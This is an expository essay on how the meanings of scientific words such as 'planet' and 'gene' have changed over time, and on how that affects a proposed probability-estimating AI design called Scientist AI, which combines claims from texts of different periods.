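# Conceptual change and semantic drift: which meaning should an AI's answer follow?

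## How a question can change its meaning while its words stay the same

Conceptual change is a change in the concept that a word expresses. The word can stay the same, so two people who ask a question in identical words, twenty years apart, may be asking different things. For example, textbook authors answered "How many planets orbit the Sun?" with nine in 1990 and eight in 2010, and both answers were true when they gave them. The count fell because the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excludes Pluto, which still orbits the Sun.

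People can usually cope with such changes in meaning. Someone who reads about nine planets in an old astronomy book knows, or soon finds out, what the author meant. The problem is harder when a single answer draws on millions of texts from different periods. Some AI researchers want to build a system that works this way, and each of its answers would have to follow one of the meanings.

### Changes of world, belief and meaning

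An answer can change because the world has changed. In 1990 no spacecraft were orbiting Saturn, and in 2010 there was one, because the probe Cassini had gone into orbit there in 2004. The answer in 1990 was correct, and "spacecraft" and "orbit" meant the same in both years.

Mercury's rotation is a case of changed belief. Until the mid-1960s, astronomers thought the planet took 88 days to turn once on its axis, the same time it takes to orbit the Sun. Radar measurements in 1965 gave about 59 days. The old answer had been false all along, since neither Mercury's rotation nor the meanings of "day" and "turn" had changed.

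The number of planets fell after 1990 because the definition of "planet" changed. The bodies themselves were still there, and the astronomers of 1990 had not miscounted. The discovery of other bodies beyond Neptune prompted the new definition, but under the old one those discoveries would have raised the count.

An answer can also change both because the world has changed and because a name now covers more. The Canadian census counted about 635,000 people in Toronto in 1991 and about 2.48 million in 2001. In 1998, the province of Ontario had merged the city with five neighbouring municipalities and kept the name. The area of the merged city already held about 2.28 million people in 1991, so about 1.65 million of the roughly 1.85 million increase came from the wider coverage of the name "Toronto", and only about 0.2 million from births and migration. A fixed boundary makes it possible to separate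 the two causes here, but often no such boundary exists.

The merger and the astronomers' vote were both events in the world, but they count as changes of meaning because they changed which people or bodies a word covers without moving any people or planets.

Each cause calls for a different treatment of the old answer. "No spacecraft orbits Saturn" remains a good record of 1990 and needs only its date. "Mercury turns once in 88 days" is an error, and a careful reader discards it. "Nine planets orbit the Sun" needs something closer to translation, because the meaning of "planet" has changed. A reader who takes it for an error will wrongly fault the author, and a reader who takes it for an outdated fact about the sky will wrongly conclude that a planet has disappeared.

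### Terms for talking about meaning

The *extension* of a term is the set of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the condition a thing must meet to belong to that set. The extension of "spacecraft orbiting Saturn" was empty in 1990 and had one member in 2010, but the intension stayed the same. With "planet", the intension changed, and this changed the extension. An intension can also change without changing the extension. If astronomers added to their definition that a planet must be heavier than the Moon, all eight planets in the Solar System would still qualify.

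*Reference* is the relation between a term and the thing, kind or quantity it stands for. "The morning star" describes something seen before sunrise and "the evening star" something seen after sunset, but both refer to Venus. Because reference can stay the same while descriptions differ, some philosophers think scientific terms keep referring to the same things even when theories change greatly.

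*Semantic drift* is gradual, mostly unplanned change in what a word means in a community. "Meat" meant food of any kind in Old English and came to mean animal flesh over some centuries, without anyone deciding it should. *Conceptual change* includes drift, as well as changes that a new theory brings about and changes that people make by decision, as astronomers did when they redefined "planet" in 2006.

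Three more terms name the meanings an answer could follow. The *original sense* of a term is what it meant when and where a given text was written. The *present sense* is what it means in competent use when someone asks the question. A *reformed sense* is a meaning someone proposes as an improvement on the present one, whether or not anyone has adopted it. For instance, some planetary scientists would call a body a planet if its own gravity has made it round, which would make Pluto a planet again and add several others.

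Which of these labels fits a meaning can change over time. The sense of "planet" in which there are nine planets is the original sense for someone reading a 1990 textbook today, but it was the present sense for the students who first used that book. The 2006 definition began as a reformed sense and became the present one once astronomers and teachers adopted it.

### An AI that answers with a probability

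Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. The design combines a *world model*, which represents the world and generates theories to explain data, with a second component that uses the world model to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a more formal account of the central part, called the Predictor. The researchers hope that a system trained only to estimate what is true, and not to achieve anything through its answers, would have no incentive to flatter or deceive.

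A user enters a statement into the Predictor and gets back the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. The large language models behind today's chatbots also compute probabilities, but of which words come next in a text, and a false sentence can be a very likely continuation.

The design contains a vast collection of true-or-false variables, which Bengio and colleagues call *statement-variables*. Each is named after a sentence, so the variable *v*<sub>*s*</sub> is 1 if the statement *s* is true and 0 if it is false. Only a sentence that describes a definite property of the world can name a variable, which rules out "Red is the best color" but allows "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

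In most earlier probabilistic models, a variable got its meaning from examples its builders supplied. In Scientist AI, a piece of text gives the variable its meaning, as Bengio explained in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). Users can therefore ask about anything they can put into words, including things not directly observed in the training data. This also makes the design sensitive to changes of meaning, since a variable is only as definite as the sentence that names it.

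A preparatory step called contextualization sorts every record in the training data into one of two kinds. Most become *communication acts*, which record that a named source said something at a given time, without endorsing it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim by the Flat Earth Society in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record establishes only that the society made the claim. Tweets are also treated as communication acts, and according to Bengio, so are claims in scientific papers.

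The other kind uses *factual syntax*, wording that presents a statement as being about the world itself. In the observed data, the designers reserve it for direct measurements, the output of computer programs that someone has actually run, and proven statements. Hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed can also take this form, and so can users' questions. A user can therefore ask whether the Earth is flat rather than whether a person would say it is.

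The truth of what a source said is a *latent variable*, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the system has to infer it from the data. Whenever a record shows that author A wrote X, the design requires the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of why A wrote it, alongside any others it can find. Returning to the flat Earth example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, Bengio said that even if many people claimed the Earth was flat, the system could still explain their words better by the psychology and culture of a group with false beliefs, because that explanation fits everything else in the data.

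The number that comes out is an estimate of a *posterior probability*. A statement has some probability before a given body of evidence comes in, called the prior. Its posterior probability is what that figure becomes afterwards, as explanations that predicted the evidence well gain weight and those that predicted it badly lose weight. In symbols, the Predictor aims at

*P*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, *D*<sub>*n*</sub>),

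where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is any context that the user supplies, *D*<sub>*n*</sub> is the set of *n* records and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior, which favours theories with shorter descriptions.

Records of what people wrote can be evidence about a fact, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the statement "Mercury turns once on its axis in about 59 days" has a prior probability of 0.5, and an astronomer would write it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. One such record raises the probability that the statement is true to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A second, independent record raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Older records in favour of 88 days would lower the probability, until the system found a good explanation of why earlier observers had been wrong.

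This is still a design, and nobody has yet shown a finished system that works this way. Bengio and colleagues describe their case as two "semi-formal arguments", one for accuracy and one for safety. Some of their results are theorems, but others rest on assumptions that they want future builders to test, including that the trained system will interpret sentences as their users intend. They give requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, for training and evaluating core components. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the organisation had not decided what its eventual product would be, and that its immediate goal was a guardrail, a tool that checks the behaviour of other companies' models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI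 in check?*, a first demonstration of working products should follow in 2027.

### One sentence, several variables

The design handles a changing world by putting the date into the statement, as in the example about rain in Montreal. The posterior accounts for changing beliefs, since the probability of the old claim falls when developers retrain the system on a larger dataset that includes new measurements.

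A date helps much less when a word's meaning has changed. The date in "In 1990, eight planets orbited the Sun" fixes which state of the Solar System the sentence describes, but not which sense of "planet" it uses. The sentence is false in the 1990 sense of the word and true in the present sense.

The two textbooks show how this would enter the data. Counting planets takes a classification as well as a telescope, so both totals would be recorded as communication acts rather than direct measurements. One author wrote in 1990 that nine planets orbit the Sun, and another wrote in 2010 that eight do. The system must then consider whether each claim is true. If "planet" has one meaning throughout, the claims contradict each other and at least one author was wrong, but both were right. The records include dates, but Bengio and colleagues mention dates, along with venue and identity, as a help in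 judging how reliable a source is, not in determining what its words meant.

They do foresee that a sentence may be ambiguous and want any remaining ambiguity to show up as uncertainty in the answer, which is better than a confident misreading. Still, a user who receives 0.7 for "Eight planets orbit the Sun" cannot tell from the number whether the doubt is about the astronomy or the meaning of "planet".

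Bengio raised a related worry when an audience member at his talk asked which part of the programme might turn out to be hard. He answered that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that would compare the system's interpretation of its variables with that of an ordinary language model. This drift would happen inside the trained system, whereas the meaning of "planet" changed among speakers. Even a system that tracked their usage perfectly would face that change, because speakers in 1990 and 2010 used the word differently.

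"Eight planets orbit the Sun" is false in the 1990 textbook's sense of "planet", true in the present sense, and false again in the reformed sense that counts every round body. The same string of words can therefore name at least three statement-variables, and their values are not all the same. A user who types the string gets one probability, so someone has to decide which variable that probability is about.

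## How two scientific words changed: planet and gene

Choosing which meaning an answer should follow requires knowing which meanings the word has had. The histories of "planet" and "gene" are both well documented, and the two words changed in different ways. Astronomers voted on a definition of "planet", while biologists found that they had been using "gene" for several things and have never agreed on a single definition.

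### From wandering lights to worlds

"Planet" comes from a Greek word for "wanderer". As Howells explains in *How do you define a planet?* (2026), Greek astronomers used it for any bright object that moved against the fixed stars. They counted seven: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. They excluded the Earth because they thought it was the motionless centre of everything.

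In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a theory in which the Earth moves around the Sun. Astronomers who accepted it took the Sun off the list of planets and put the Earth on. This was partly a discovery, since the Earth does move. But if "planet" had kept meaning a light that wanders across the sky, the Sun would still have been one and the Earth would not. So the astronomers also had to decide that some other feature mattered more than wandering.

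Popular histories usually give orbiting the Sun as the defining feature of a planet, which excludes the Moon. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Moons Are Planets*. In a five-year study of the astronomical literature, they found that astronomers went on calling moons planets until the 1920s. Galileo called four moons of Jupiter planets when he announced them in 1610. Johannes Kepler introduced the terms *primary planet*, for a body that orbits only the Sun, and *secondary planet*, for one that also orbits another planet.

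Galileo had a reason to keep counting the Moon as a planet. His telescope showed that it had mountains and shone by reflected light, so at least one planet was a rocky world like the Earth. That made it easier to believe that the Earth was a planet too, but only if the Moon belonged to the same class as the other planets.

Metzger and colleagues trace the idea that moons are not planets to the general public. Until about the 1850s, textbooks by non-astronomers taught that moons were planets, but most later ones taught that they were not. In 1880 the astronomer Richard Proctor still told readers that the Moon was a planet, although people commonly regarded it as "a mere satellite".

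### Ceres and the asteroids

Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres in 1801, in the gap between Mars and Jupiter where many astronomers expected a planet. A year later Heinrich Olbers found Pallas at almost the same distance from the Sun. William Herschel proposed calling both "asteroids", meaning star-like, because they were too small to show a disc in his telescope. Most writers went on counting them as planets. An 1828 textbook quoted by the U.S. Naval Observatory lists eleven planets, including Ceres, Pallas, Juno and Vesta.

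By the end of 1851, astronomers had discovered fifteen asteroids. Soter (2006) writes in *What is a Planet?* that the growing number made it unwieldy to treat them as planets, and that astronomers accepted them as a separate population when they began to number them in order of discovery. Astronomy's *How asteroids lost their planethood* cites the astronomer James Hilton, who similarly dates the change to the 1850s and 1860s.

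Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, date asteroids' loss of planet status a century later. They quote an 1867 notice celebrating the hundredth known primary planet, and they used Google Scholar to count the terms in scholarly papers. For every 100 papers containing "asteroid", an average of about 44 contained "small planet" or "minor planet" between 1801 and 1957. By 1961 the figure had dropped to about 11. They attribute the change to a 1953 paper by Gerard Kuiper, which explained why asteroids would have formed differently from the large planets, and to the large amount of data on asteroids' shapes and composition that followed.

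The counts are weaker evidence than the quotations. An author can use "minor planet" as a fixed name without meaning that the object is a planet, as astronomers now do with "dwarf planet". Hughes and Marsden, in *Planet, Asteroid, Minor Planet* (2007), found that "asteroid" had become more widespread over the previous 20 to 30 years, well after 1961.

The quotations suggest that "planet" had both a wide and a narrow use for a long time. In 1951 the magazine *Science News-Letter* reported that thousands of known planets circled the Sun, and that it was still right to name nine "chief planets". Astronomers discovered new facts about asteroids, and the use of the word then changed gradually, with no set date, as individual authors chose their terms.

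### Pluto, Eris and the vote of 2006

The discovery of Pluto in 1930 added a planet without changing the meaning of the word. Astronomers had been looking for a body that would explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit, and they thought Pluto was that body. The irregularities turned out to be illusory. Early estimates gave Pluto nearly the mass of the Earth, as *Historical Reflections on the Work of IAU Commission 4 (Ephemerides)* (2015) recounts, but the official figure was about a tenth of the Earth's mass in 1976 and about one 450th by 2006. Pluto remained on the list of planets throughout these revisions.

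Starting in 1992, astronomers found that Pluto belongs to the Kuiper Belt, a large population of icy bodies beyond Neptune. In 2005 they discovered Eris, which they first thought was larger than Pluto and now think is slightly smaller but heavier. It was hard to see why Pluto should count as a planet and Eris should not.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) also had a practical reason to decide what counted as a planet. It had a procedure for naming small bodies but none for new planets, so its leaders thought they could not name Eris until they knew whether it was a planet. A committee drafted a definition based mainly on roundness, and the leadership told it to keep the draft secret until the IAU's General Assembly met in Prague in August 2006. Many astronomers who study orbits objected, and a group of members wrote an alternative within days.

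IAU (2006) published the result as Resolution 5A. A planet in the Solar System is a body that

- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

The third condition requires a body to dominate its part of the Solar System by mass, but the resolution gives no measure of this. Margot later proposed one in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015). Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, which makes it a "dwarf planet". A footnote to the resolution names the eight planets.

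The IAU passed Resolution 5A "with a great majority", according to its press release, but nobody counted the votes. Resolution 5B would have put the word "classical" before "planet" in the definition, so that dwarf planets such as Pluto could count as another kind of planet. It failed, with only 91 votes in favor.

Resolution 6A, which named Pluto a dwarf planet and the prototype of a new class of objects, passed by 237 votes to 157. The press release gives 17 abstentions, but the official record in the IAU's *Twenty Sixth General Assembly* (2008) gives 30. By the official count, 424 people took part, about 4% of the IAU's 9,785 members. Resolution 6B, which proposed the name "plutonian objects" for the new class, failed by 183 votes to 186.

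Eyewitnesses disagree about the main vote. Ron Ekers, the IAU's president at the time, recalled that it passed comfortably. Owen Gingerich, who chaired the drafting committee and watched online, remembered a margin of about six votes in 400. The only recorded vote anywhere near that close was on 6B, so he may have been thinking of that one.

The table shows the usual list of planets at five dates, along with other bodies that astronomers also called planets.

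| Date | The usual list | Number | Also called planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greece | Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 7 | None |
| 1610, among followers of Copernicus | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 6 | The Moon and four moons of Jupiter |
| 1828 | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Vesta, Juno, Ceres, Pallas, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus | 11 | Moons, as "secondary planets" |
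| 1951 | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, Pluto | 9 | Thousands of asteroids |
| After August 2006 | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune | 8 | Dwarf planets and large moons, among some planetary scientists |

### Did the vote break with scientific usage?

Metzger and colleagues argue that the IAU adopted a popular meaning and presented it as a scientific one. On their account, astronomers lost interest in planets between about 1910 and 1955 and came to follow the public in not counting moons as planets. Since about 1960, when space missions began to send back detailed data, planetary scientists have again called large moons planets in their research.

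They also think orbits are a poor basis for classification, because orbits change. Neptune's moon Triton probably orbited the Sun until Neptune captured it. For a scientist who wants to explain mountains, volcanoes or atmospheres, what a body is like matters more than what it currently orbits.

Metzger and colleagues also object to the IAU's procedure. Its bye-laws required six months' notice of scientific motions, and many planetary scientists were not members or did not attend. Metzger's group would rather let definitions emerge from published research, and points out that biologists have argued over "species" for centuries without voting on a definition.

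Soter had set out the scientific case for something like the third condition in a paper he submitted eight days before the vote. He divided each body's mass by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The ratio is about 1.7 million for the Earth and 5,100 for Mars, which has the lowest ratio of the eight planets. For Ceres it is one third, and Pluto has only about 7% of the mass of the Kuiper Belt. No known body in the Solar System has a ratio in the wide gap between those of Mars and Ceres. Roundness has no such gap, so any line between round and not quite round would be arbitrary.

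Mike Brown, the astronomer who discovered Eris, appeals to ordinary usage instead. In *Pluto still isn't a planet* (2026), he argues that anyone who counts Pluto as a planet because it is round and geologically interesting must also count the Moon, yet hardly anyone thinks astronauts have walked on another planet. He adds that nobody mentioned the importance of a geophysical definition before the discussions that led to Pluto's demotion.

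That historical claim is too strong. Galileo and Proctor both classed the Moon as a planet, and Soter himself cites a 2002 proposal to use roundness as the lower limit. But Brown is right about how most people now use the word, and Metzger and colleagues concede that astronomers had come to use it that way too. The 2006 definition left out moons, which followed one group of scientists' usage and departed from another's. It broke more sharply with usage by excluding Pluto, which had been on the usual list of planets for 76 years.

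The two sides agree about nearly all the facts, including that the Kuiper Belt exists, that Pluto is round and that the eight planets dominate their orbits. Astronomers discovered those facts, but using orbits to settle what counts as a planet was a decision. The size of Soter's gap supports that decision but does not make it necessary. Someone who studies volcanoes can accept Soter's figures and still want a word that covers both Pluto and the Moon.

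### Genes before DNA

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in his 1909 book *Elemente der exakten Erblichkeitslehre*. *The Ever-Evolving Concept of the Gene* quotes a passage in which he applies the word to the separate "conditions, foundations and determiners" that specify an organism's characteristics. Johannsen was naming whatever plays this part in inheritance, without saying what it was made of. From 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan's work showed that genes sit on chromosomes, the threadlike structures that cells copy when they divide. This discovery about the things Johannsen had named did not require a new meaning for the word.

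In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum reported experiments suggesting that each gene controls one enzyme, a protein that drives a particular chemical reaction. They damaged a bread mould with X-rays, looked for strains that could no longer make a substance they needed, such as a vitamin, and traced each fault to a single gene. Biologists summed up the idea as "one gene, one enzyme". It began as a hypothesis that could have been false, but it later became part of how many biologists explained the word "gene". It was then no longer obvious that a sequence that coded for no protein was a gene.

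### Benzer's three units

Geneticists had been using "gene" to mean the unit that affects a characteristic, the smallest unit that can mutate, and the smallest unit that can be exchanged when chromosomes swap pieces. They generally assumed these were the same. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer tested that assumption on a virus that infects bacteria.

Benzer collected mutant viruses that could not grow in a certain strain of bacteria. He infected those bacteria with two mutants at once. If the viruses grew, each must have supplied something the other lacked, so the damage lay in different units of function; if they did not, it lay in the same unit. He then let pairs of mutants swap pieces of DNA in another strain, where both could grow, and tested their offspring in the first strain. Only offspring with an undamaged sequence could grow there, so he could detect a single exchange among a million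 or more viruses.

Both the exchanges and mutations turned out to happen at many different points inside a single unit of function. Benzer called the unit of function the *cistron*, the smallest unit of exchange the *recon*, and the smallest unit of mutation the *muton*.

The discovery that the units of function, recombination and mutation differ did not settle which of them should keep the name "gene". Without ever voting on it, biologists mostly came to use the name for the unit of function, and they stopped using "recon" and "muton" once it was clear that both could be as small as a single pair of DNA letters. An author writing about the size of a gene before Benzer's work might have meant any of the three units, and may not have realised that there was a choice.

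### The molecular gene and its successors

According to *Concepts and Terms in Genetic Research*, between about 1950 and the early 1980s biologists came to define a gene as a linear sequence of DNA that specifies how to make a particular protein. This is narrower than Johannsen's idea. Some DNA regulates other genes without coding for any protein. A change in such DNA can alter an inherited characteristic, so the DNA can fit his description but not the molecular one.

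The molecular definition soon had problems too. In 1977 researchers found that the coding parts of a gene are often separated by stretches that the cell cuts out of the gene's RNA copy. The cell can join the remaining parts in different combinations, so one stretch of DNA can yield several proteins. Genes can also overlap, and some RNA functions without being translated into protein.

ENCODE, a project to identify the working parts of human DNA, began with a detailed study of about 1% of the genome. In response to the findings, Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a gene is a group of DNA sequences that together encode "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products", as *The emergence of the postgenomic gene* quotes them. Under this definition, genes are identified by starting from the finished products and working back to the DNA. Suppose one protein comes from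 DNA segments A and B, and another from B and C. Because both proteins use B, all three segments make one gene. If the second protein came from C and D instead, there would be two genes.

A year earlier, 25 researchers had debated for two days before agreeing on a different definition for the Sequence Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing genomes. *Beyond the Gene* reports that their definition describes a region that corresponds to "a unit of inheritance" and is associated with regulatory or other functional sequences. So Johannsen's idea was still in use nearly a century later, alongside a definition that starts from molecular products. Researchers chose both definitions in light of discoveries, but neither has the standing in biology that the IAU's definition of a planet has in astronomy.

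### How many human genes are there?

Estimates of the number of human genes that code for proteins have fallen a long way. As *Pseudogene-derived lncRNAs* recounts, a 1994 estimate was 64,000 to 71,000. In 2001, with the genome largely sequenced, the company Celera arrived at 26,500 to 38,600. The current figure from GENCODE, a project that catalogues human and mouse genes, is 19,442. Researchers were asking the same question each time, and the early answers were wrong, like the old figure for Mercury's rotation. (An estimate of 120,000 from 2000 was for all "actively transcribed" genes, so it does not belong in quite the same series.)

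Changing what counts as a gene also changes the answer, even with the data held fixed. Release 50 of the catalogue, which GENCODE (2026) published in June, makes this easy to see:

| What counts as a gene | Number in release 50 |
|---|---|
| Only protein-coding genes | 19,442 |
| Also genes for long and small non-coding RNA | 62,935 |
| Everything in the catalogue's total | 78,733 |

The middle figure also includes 35,885 genes for long non-coding RNA and 7,608 for small non-coding RNA. Most of the remaining difference comes from 14,702 pseudogenes, which are generally disabled copies of genes. Steven Salzberg's definition in *Open questions* (2018) is meant to exclude them. The definition covers DNA that a cell copies into functional RNA or uses to make a functional protein, but Salzberg admits it leaves open what "functional" means.

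For non-coding genes, it is harder to tell whether the count rose because of better counting or a wider definition. GENCODE's release 6, from early in the project, listed 20,540 protein-coding genes and 10,782 long non-coding RNA genes. The protein-coding count has since fallen by about 5%, while the long non-coding count has more than tripled. New sequencing methods that read longer stretches of RNA explain part of the growth. But finding an RNA molecule does not show that it has a function, and researchers disagree about whether the DNA it was copied from should count as a gene. Sandwalk's *How many lncRNA genes in the human genome?* (2025) gives published estimates ranging from under 20,000 to over 200,000, and criticizes most of them for not defining "gene".

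The change in "planet" has a date and a text because the IAU voted on it. Someone who finds a count of planets in an astronomy textbook can make a good guess at what "planet" means there from the year of publication, although the guess may be wrong if the book is by a planetary scientist who ignores the vote. The year helps much less with "gene", because the older and newer meanings are all still in use. An AI that knows only that a question about the number of human genes was asked in 2026 could defend 19,442, 62,935 or 78,733 as the answer, all from the same page of the same catalogue.

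## Pooling claims from different periods as evidence

A system that combines claims from different periods can reach a wrong answer even when every author was right.

### Forty claims about Pluto

Suppose twenty sources from before August 2006 say "Pluto is a planet" and twenty later ones deny it. Each source affirms the sentence with probability 0.95 if the sentence is true and 0.05 if it is false. Before reading them, the system gives the sentence a probability of 0.5.

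The calculation is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that the sentence is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds start at 1. Each source that affirms the sentence multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each source that denies it divides them by 19. If *a* sources affirm it and *b* deny it, the result is

odds = 19<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>.

With twenty on each side the odds stay at 1, so the posterior is 50%. It is 50% only because the two counts are equal, although it looks like sensible caution. If a library scans five more old textbooks, the odds become 19<sup>5</sup> = 2,476,099, or about 2.5 million to one that Pluto is a planet. Five extra recent textbooks would instead make the odds equally strong that it isn't, though neither set of books adds any information about Pluto.

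Giving each sense of "planet" its own variable solves the problem. The twenty old sources are then evidence only about whether Pluto is a planet in the pre-2006 sense, and the odds that it is are 19<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, to one. The twenty later sources give equally strong odds that Pluto is not a planet in the 2006 sense. Both answers are near certain, and adding five more old textbooks makes no practical difference to either.

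Real textbooks copy from one another, so a careful system would not count them all as independent. This makes the single-variable answer less extreme, but it is still wrong. Suppose every group of five textbooks copies one original. The 25 old texts then count as five sources and the 20 later ones as four, so the odds that Pluto is a planet are 19 to one, a probability of 95%.

The pooled answer will follow whichever period has more text. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (Zichert and Simons, 2026) notes that recent decades often dominate digitised collections, while earlier periods can be sparse. Pooling would therefore often favour the present sense, and a developer who tested the system only on present-day questions might not notice a problem.

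Pooling causes a second problem if the system has to estimate how reliable its sources are. If it uses one variable for the sentence, half of the forty sources must be wrong about Pluto, and the best-fitting estimate of their reliability is 50%. The system would then have a reason to distrust the same sources about Pluto's orbit, which they described correctly.

### What the Scientist AI design assumes

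Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this calculation, but several of their assumptions are relevant to it. One is that the Explainer, the component that proposes explanations for each record, must always include the truth of what the source claimed. The truth of "Pluto is a planet" must therefore appear as a latent variable for all forty records, but this rule does not specify whether the sentence gets one such variable or several.

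Bengio and colleagues also expect it to help that the same words name both the content of a claim and the corresponding fact. They argue that learning one shared representation for the two is the most effective way to compress the data, or describe it in as little space as possible. A deviant meaning for a variable would take extra space to describe, and would rarely fit the rest of the data well enough to make up for the extra space. Paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions should all help hold the variable to its ordinary meaning, as should claims made "across authors, times, domains, and languages".

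Pooling claims from different times is difficult because meanings can change. It is right to pool translations of a sentence from the same year, since they usually share its meaning, but the same sentence may mean different things in 1990 and 2010.

Bengio and colleagues aim to show leftover ambiguity as uncertainty, which they call *semantic coverage*. A predictor has semantic coverage if it does not confidently rule out the reading that a user intended, unless the data logically warrant doing so. Suppose that nine in ten people who ask today whether Pluto is a planet mean the 2006 sense, and the rest mean the older one. A system with semantic coverage that knew only this about the user would give "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

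Pooling does not produce that number, even when it produces an intermediate one. The 50% from forty sources reflects how many textbooks are on each side, whereas the 10% reflects what people mean by the question. If a library scanned five more old textbooks, the 10% should hardly change.

The designers present semantic coverage as an assumption that any concrete system would have to test. They suggest checking whether the system's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether it treats contradictions and entailments correctly. Their examples do not include giving the system the same sentence with two different dates, but that test would be easy to add. They also give no algorithm for contextualization, so it is unclear whether that step would label a claim from 1990 with the sense its author used.

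### Would compression merge the senses or separate them?

There is a good case that a system which favours short descriptions would merge identically worded claims from different periods. One variable takes less space than two, and sharing a variable usually works because most words in most sentences keep their meanings for decades.

Sharing variables across periods also lets the system recognise old mistakes. A system that readily gave each period its own variables could decide that the astronomers who believed Mercury turned once every 88 days were right in an older sense of "day" or "turn". It would never recognise a past error, and it could no longer use old and new measurements to correct each other.

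But merging the senses makes the data longer to write down, and the difference can be calculated. In an ideal code, data with probability *p* take up −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a theory that makes the data more probable also makes them shorter to write down. With two variables, each starting at one half, the forty records about Pluto have a probability of about 0.03. With one variable, they have a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−27</sup>, because twenty reliable sources must all have been wrong. Separating the senses therefore saves about 83 bits, roughly the space ten letters take up in ordinary computer text. If the system can describe the second sense in fewer than 83 bits, separation gives the shorter account.

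The saving shrinks quickly when one of the senses is rare. With one old text against twenty later ones, a second variable makes the data only ten times more probable and saves about 3 bits. Treating the old author as mistaken then takes fewer bits than adding the variable. Compression alone would tend to separate well-documented senses and merge rare ones, although a reader is more likely to need help with the rare ones.

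Even the 83 bits do not show that the meaning changed. The system could keep one variable and add the assumption that nearly everyone before 2006 was wrong about Pluto. That explanation fits the forty records as well as two senses do, and it may take no more bits to state. To choose between them, the system needs other evidence. For Mercury, it would find radar measurements that contradict the old figure. For Pluto, it would find the text of the IAU's resolution, along with authors who disagree about the word "planet" but agree that Pluto is round and orbits the Sun.

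A system with enough of this surrounding text could plausibly interpret "planet" correctly. But the older and newer senses of "gene" are all still in use, so the system would have to find clues to the intended sense within each paper.

Current language models have the means to tell a word's senses apart. Zichert and Simons explain that older methods represented each word by one list of numbers for a whole collection of texts, which merged all its senses. Newer models compute a separate list for each occurrence of the word, based on the words around it, and researchers use these lists to detect drift. A model can therefore represent "planet" differently in a 1990 sentence and a 2010 sentence, but it might not assess the truth of the two sentences separately.

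### Adding up over the possible senses

If a system does keep the senses apart, it still has to decide which sense each source used, and often it can only guess. The usual way to handle a guess of this kind is to add up over the possibilities. Let *v*<sub>*k*</sub> be the truth of a sentence *s* in its *k*-th sense. The probability that an author writes *s* is then

*P*(author writes *s* | *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, …) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(author means sense *k*) × *P*(author writes *s* | *v*<sub>*k*</sub>).

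The first factor is a weight that can depend on the date, the publisher, the author's field and the surrounding text. The single-variable calculation amounts to giving one sense a weight of 1 in every text.

Suppose a 2008 textbook says "Pluto is a planet", and an author in that year would use the 2006 sense of "planet" with probability 0.7 and the older sense with probability 0.3. The system already knows from other texts that the sentence is true in the older sense and false in the 2006 sense. If an author would write the sentence with probability 0.95 when it is true in their sense and 0.05 when it is false, the probability of finding it is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. The older sense contributes 0.285 of that total, so the sentence is evidence about which sense the author used, raising the probability of the older one from 0.3 to 0.285/0.32, or about 0.89.

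The weights matter more when the system starts out less certain. If both variables had started at 0.5, the same sentence would have raised the older-sense variable to about 0.64 and the 2006-sense variable to about 0.82. The 2006-sense variable, which is false, would have received more of the evidence because the system had given the wrong sense more weight.

### How medicine converts old records

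Doctors and historians have long dealt with records whose terms no longer match current ones. They call assigning a modern diagnosis to a patient from the past *retrospective diagnosis*. "Consumption" meant an illness in which the patient wasted away, usually with a cough. Most cases were probably tuberculosis, but before Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1882, doctors had no test for it and could give the same name to lung cancer. In the formula, tuberculosis therefore gets a high weight, but one below 1.

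"Dropsy" is harder to convert because it meant swelling caused by a build-up of fluid, which doctors now regard as a sign of several diseases, chiefly of the heart, kidneys and liver. William Withering reported in 1785 that foxglove relieved dropsy in many of his patients. Foxglove acts on the heart, so we would expect it to help mainly those whose swelling came from heart failure. Someone who translated "dropsy" as "heart failure" throughout his reports would wrongly count some of his unsuccessful cases as evidence against the drug. Other details in a record can make one disease more likely. For example, swelling in a child who has just had scarlet fever suggests kidney disease.

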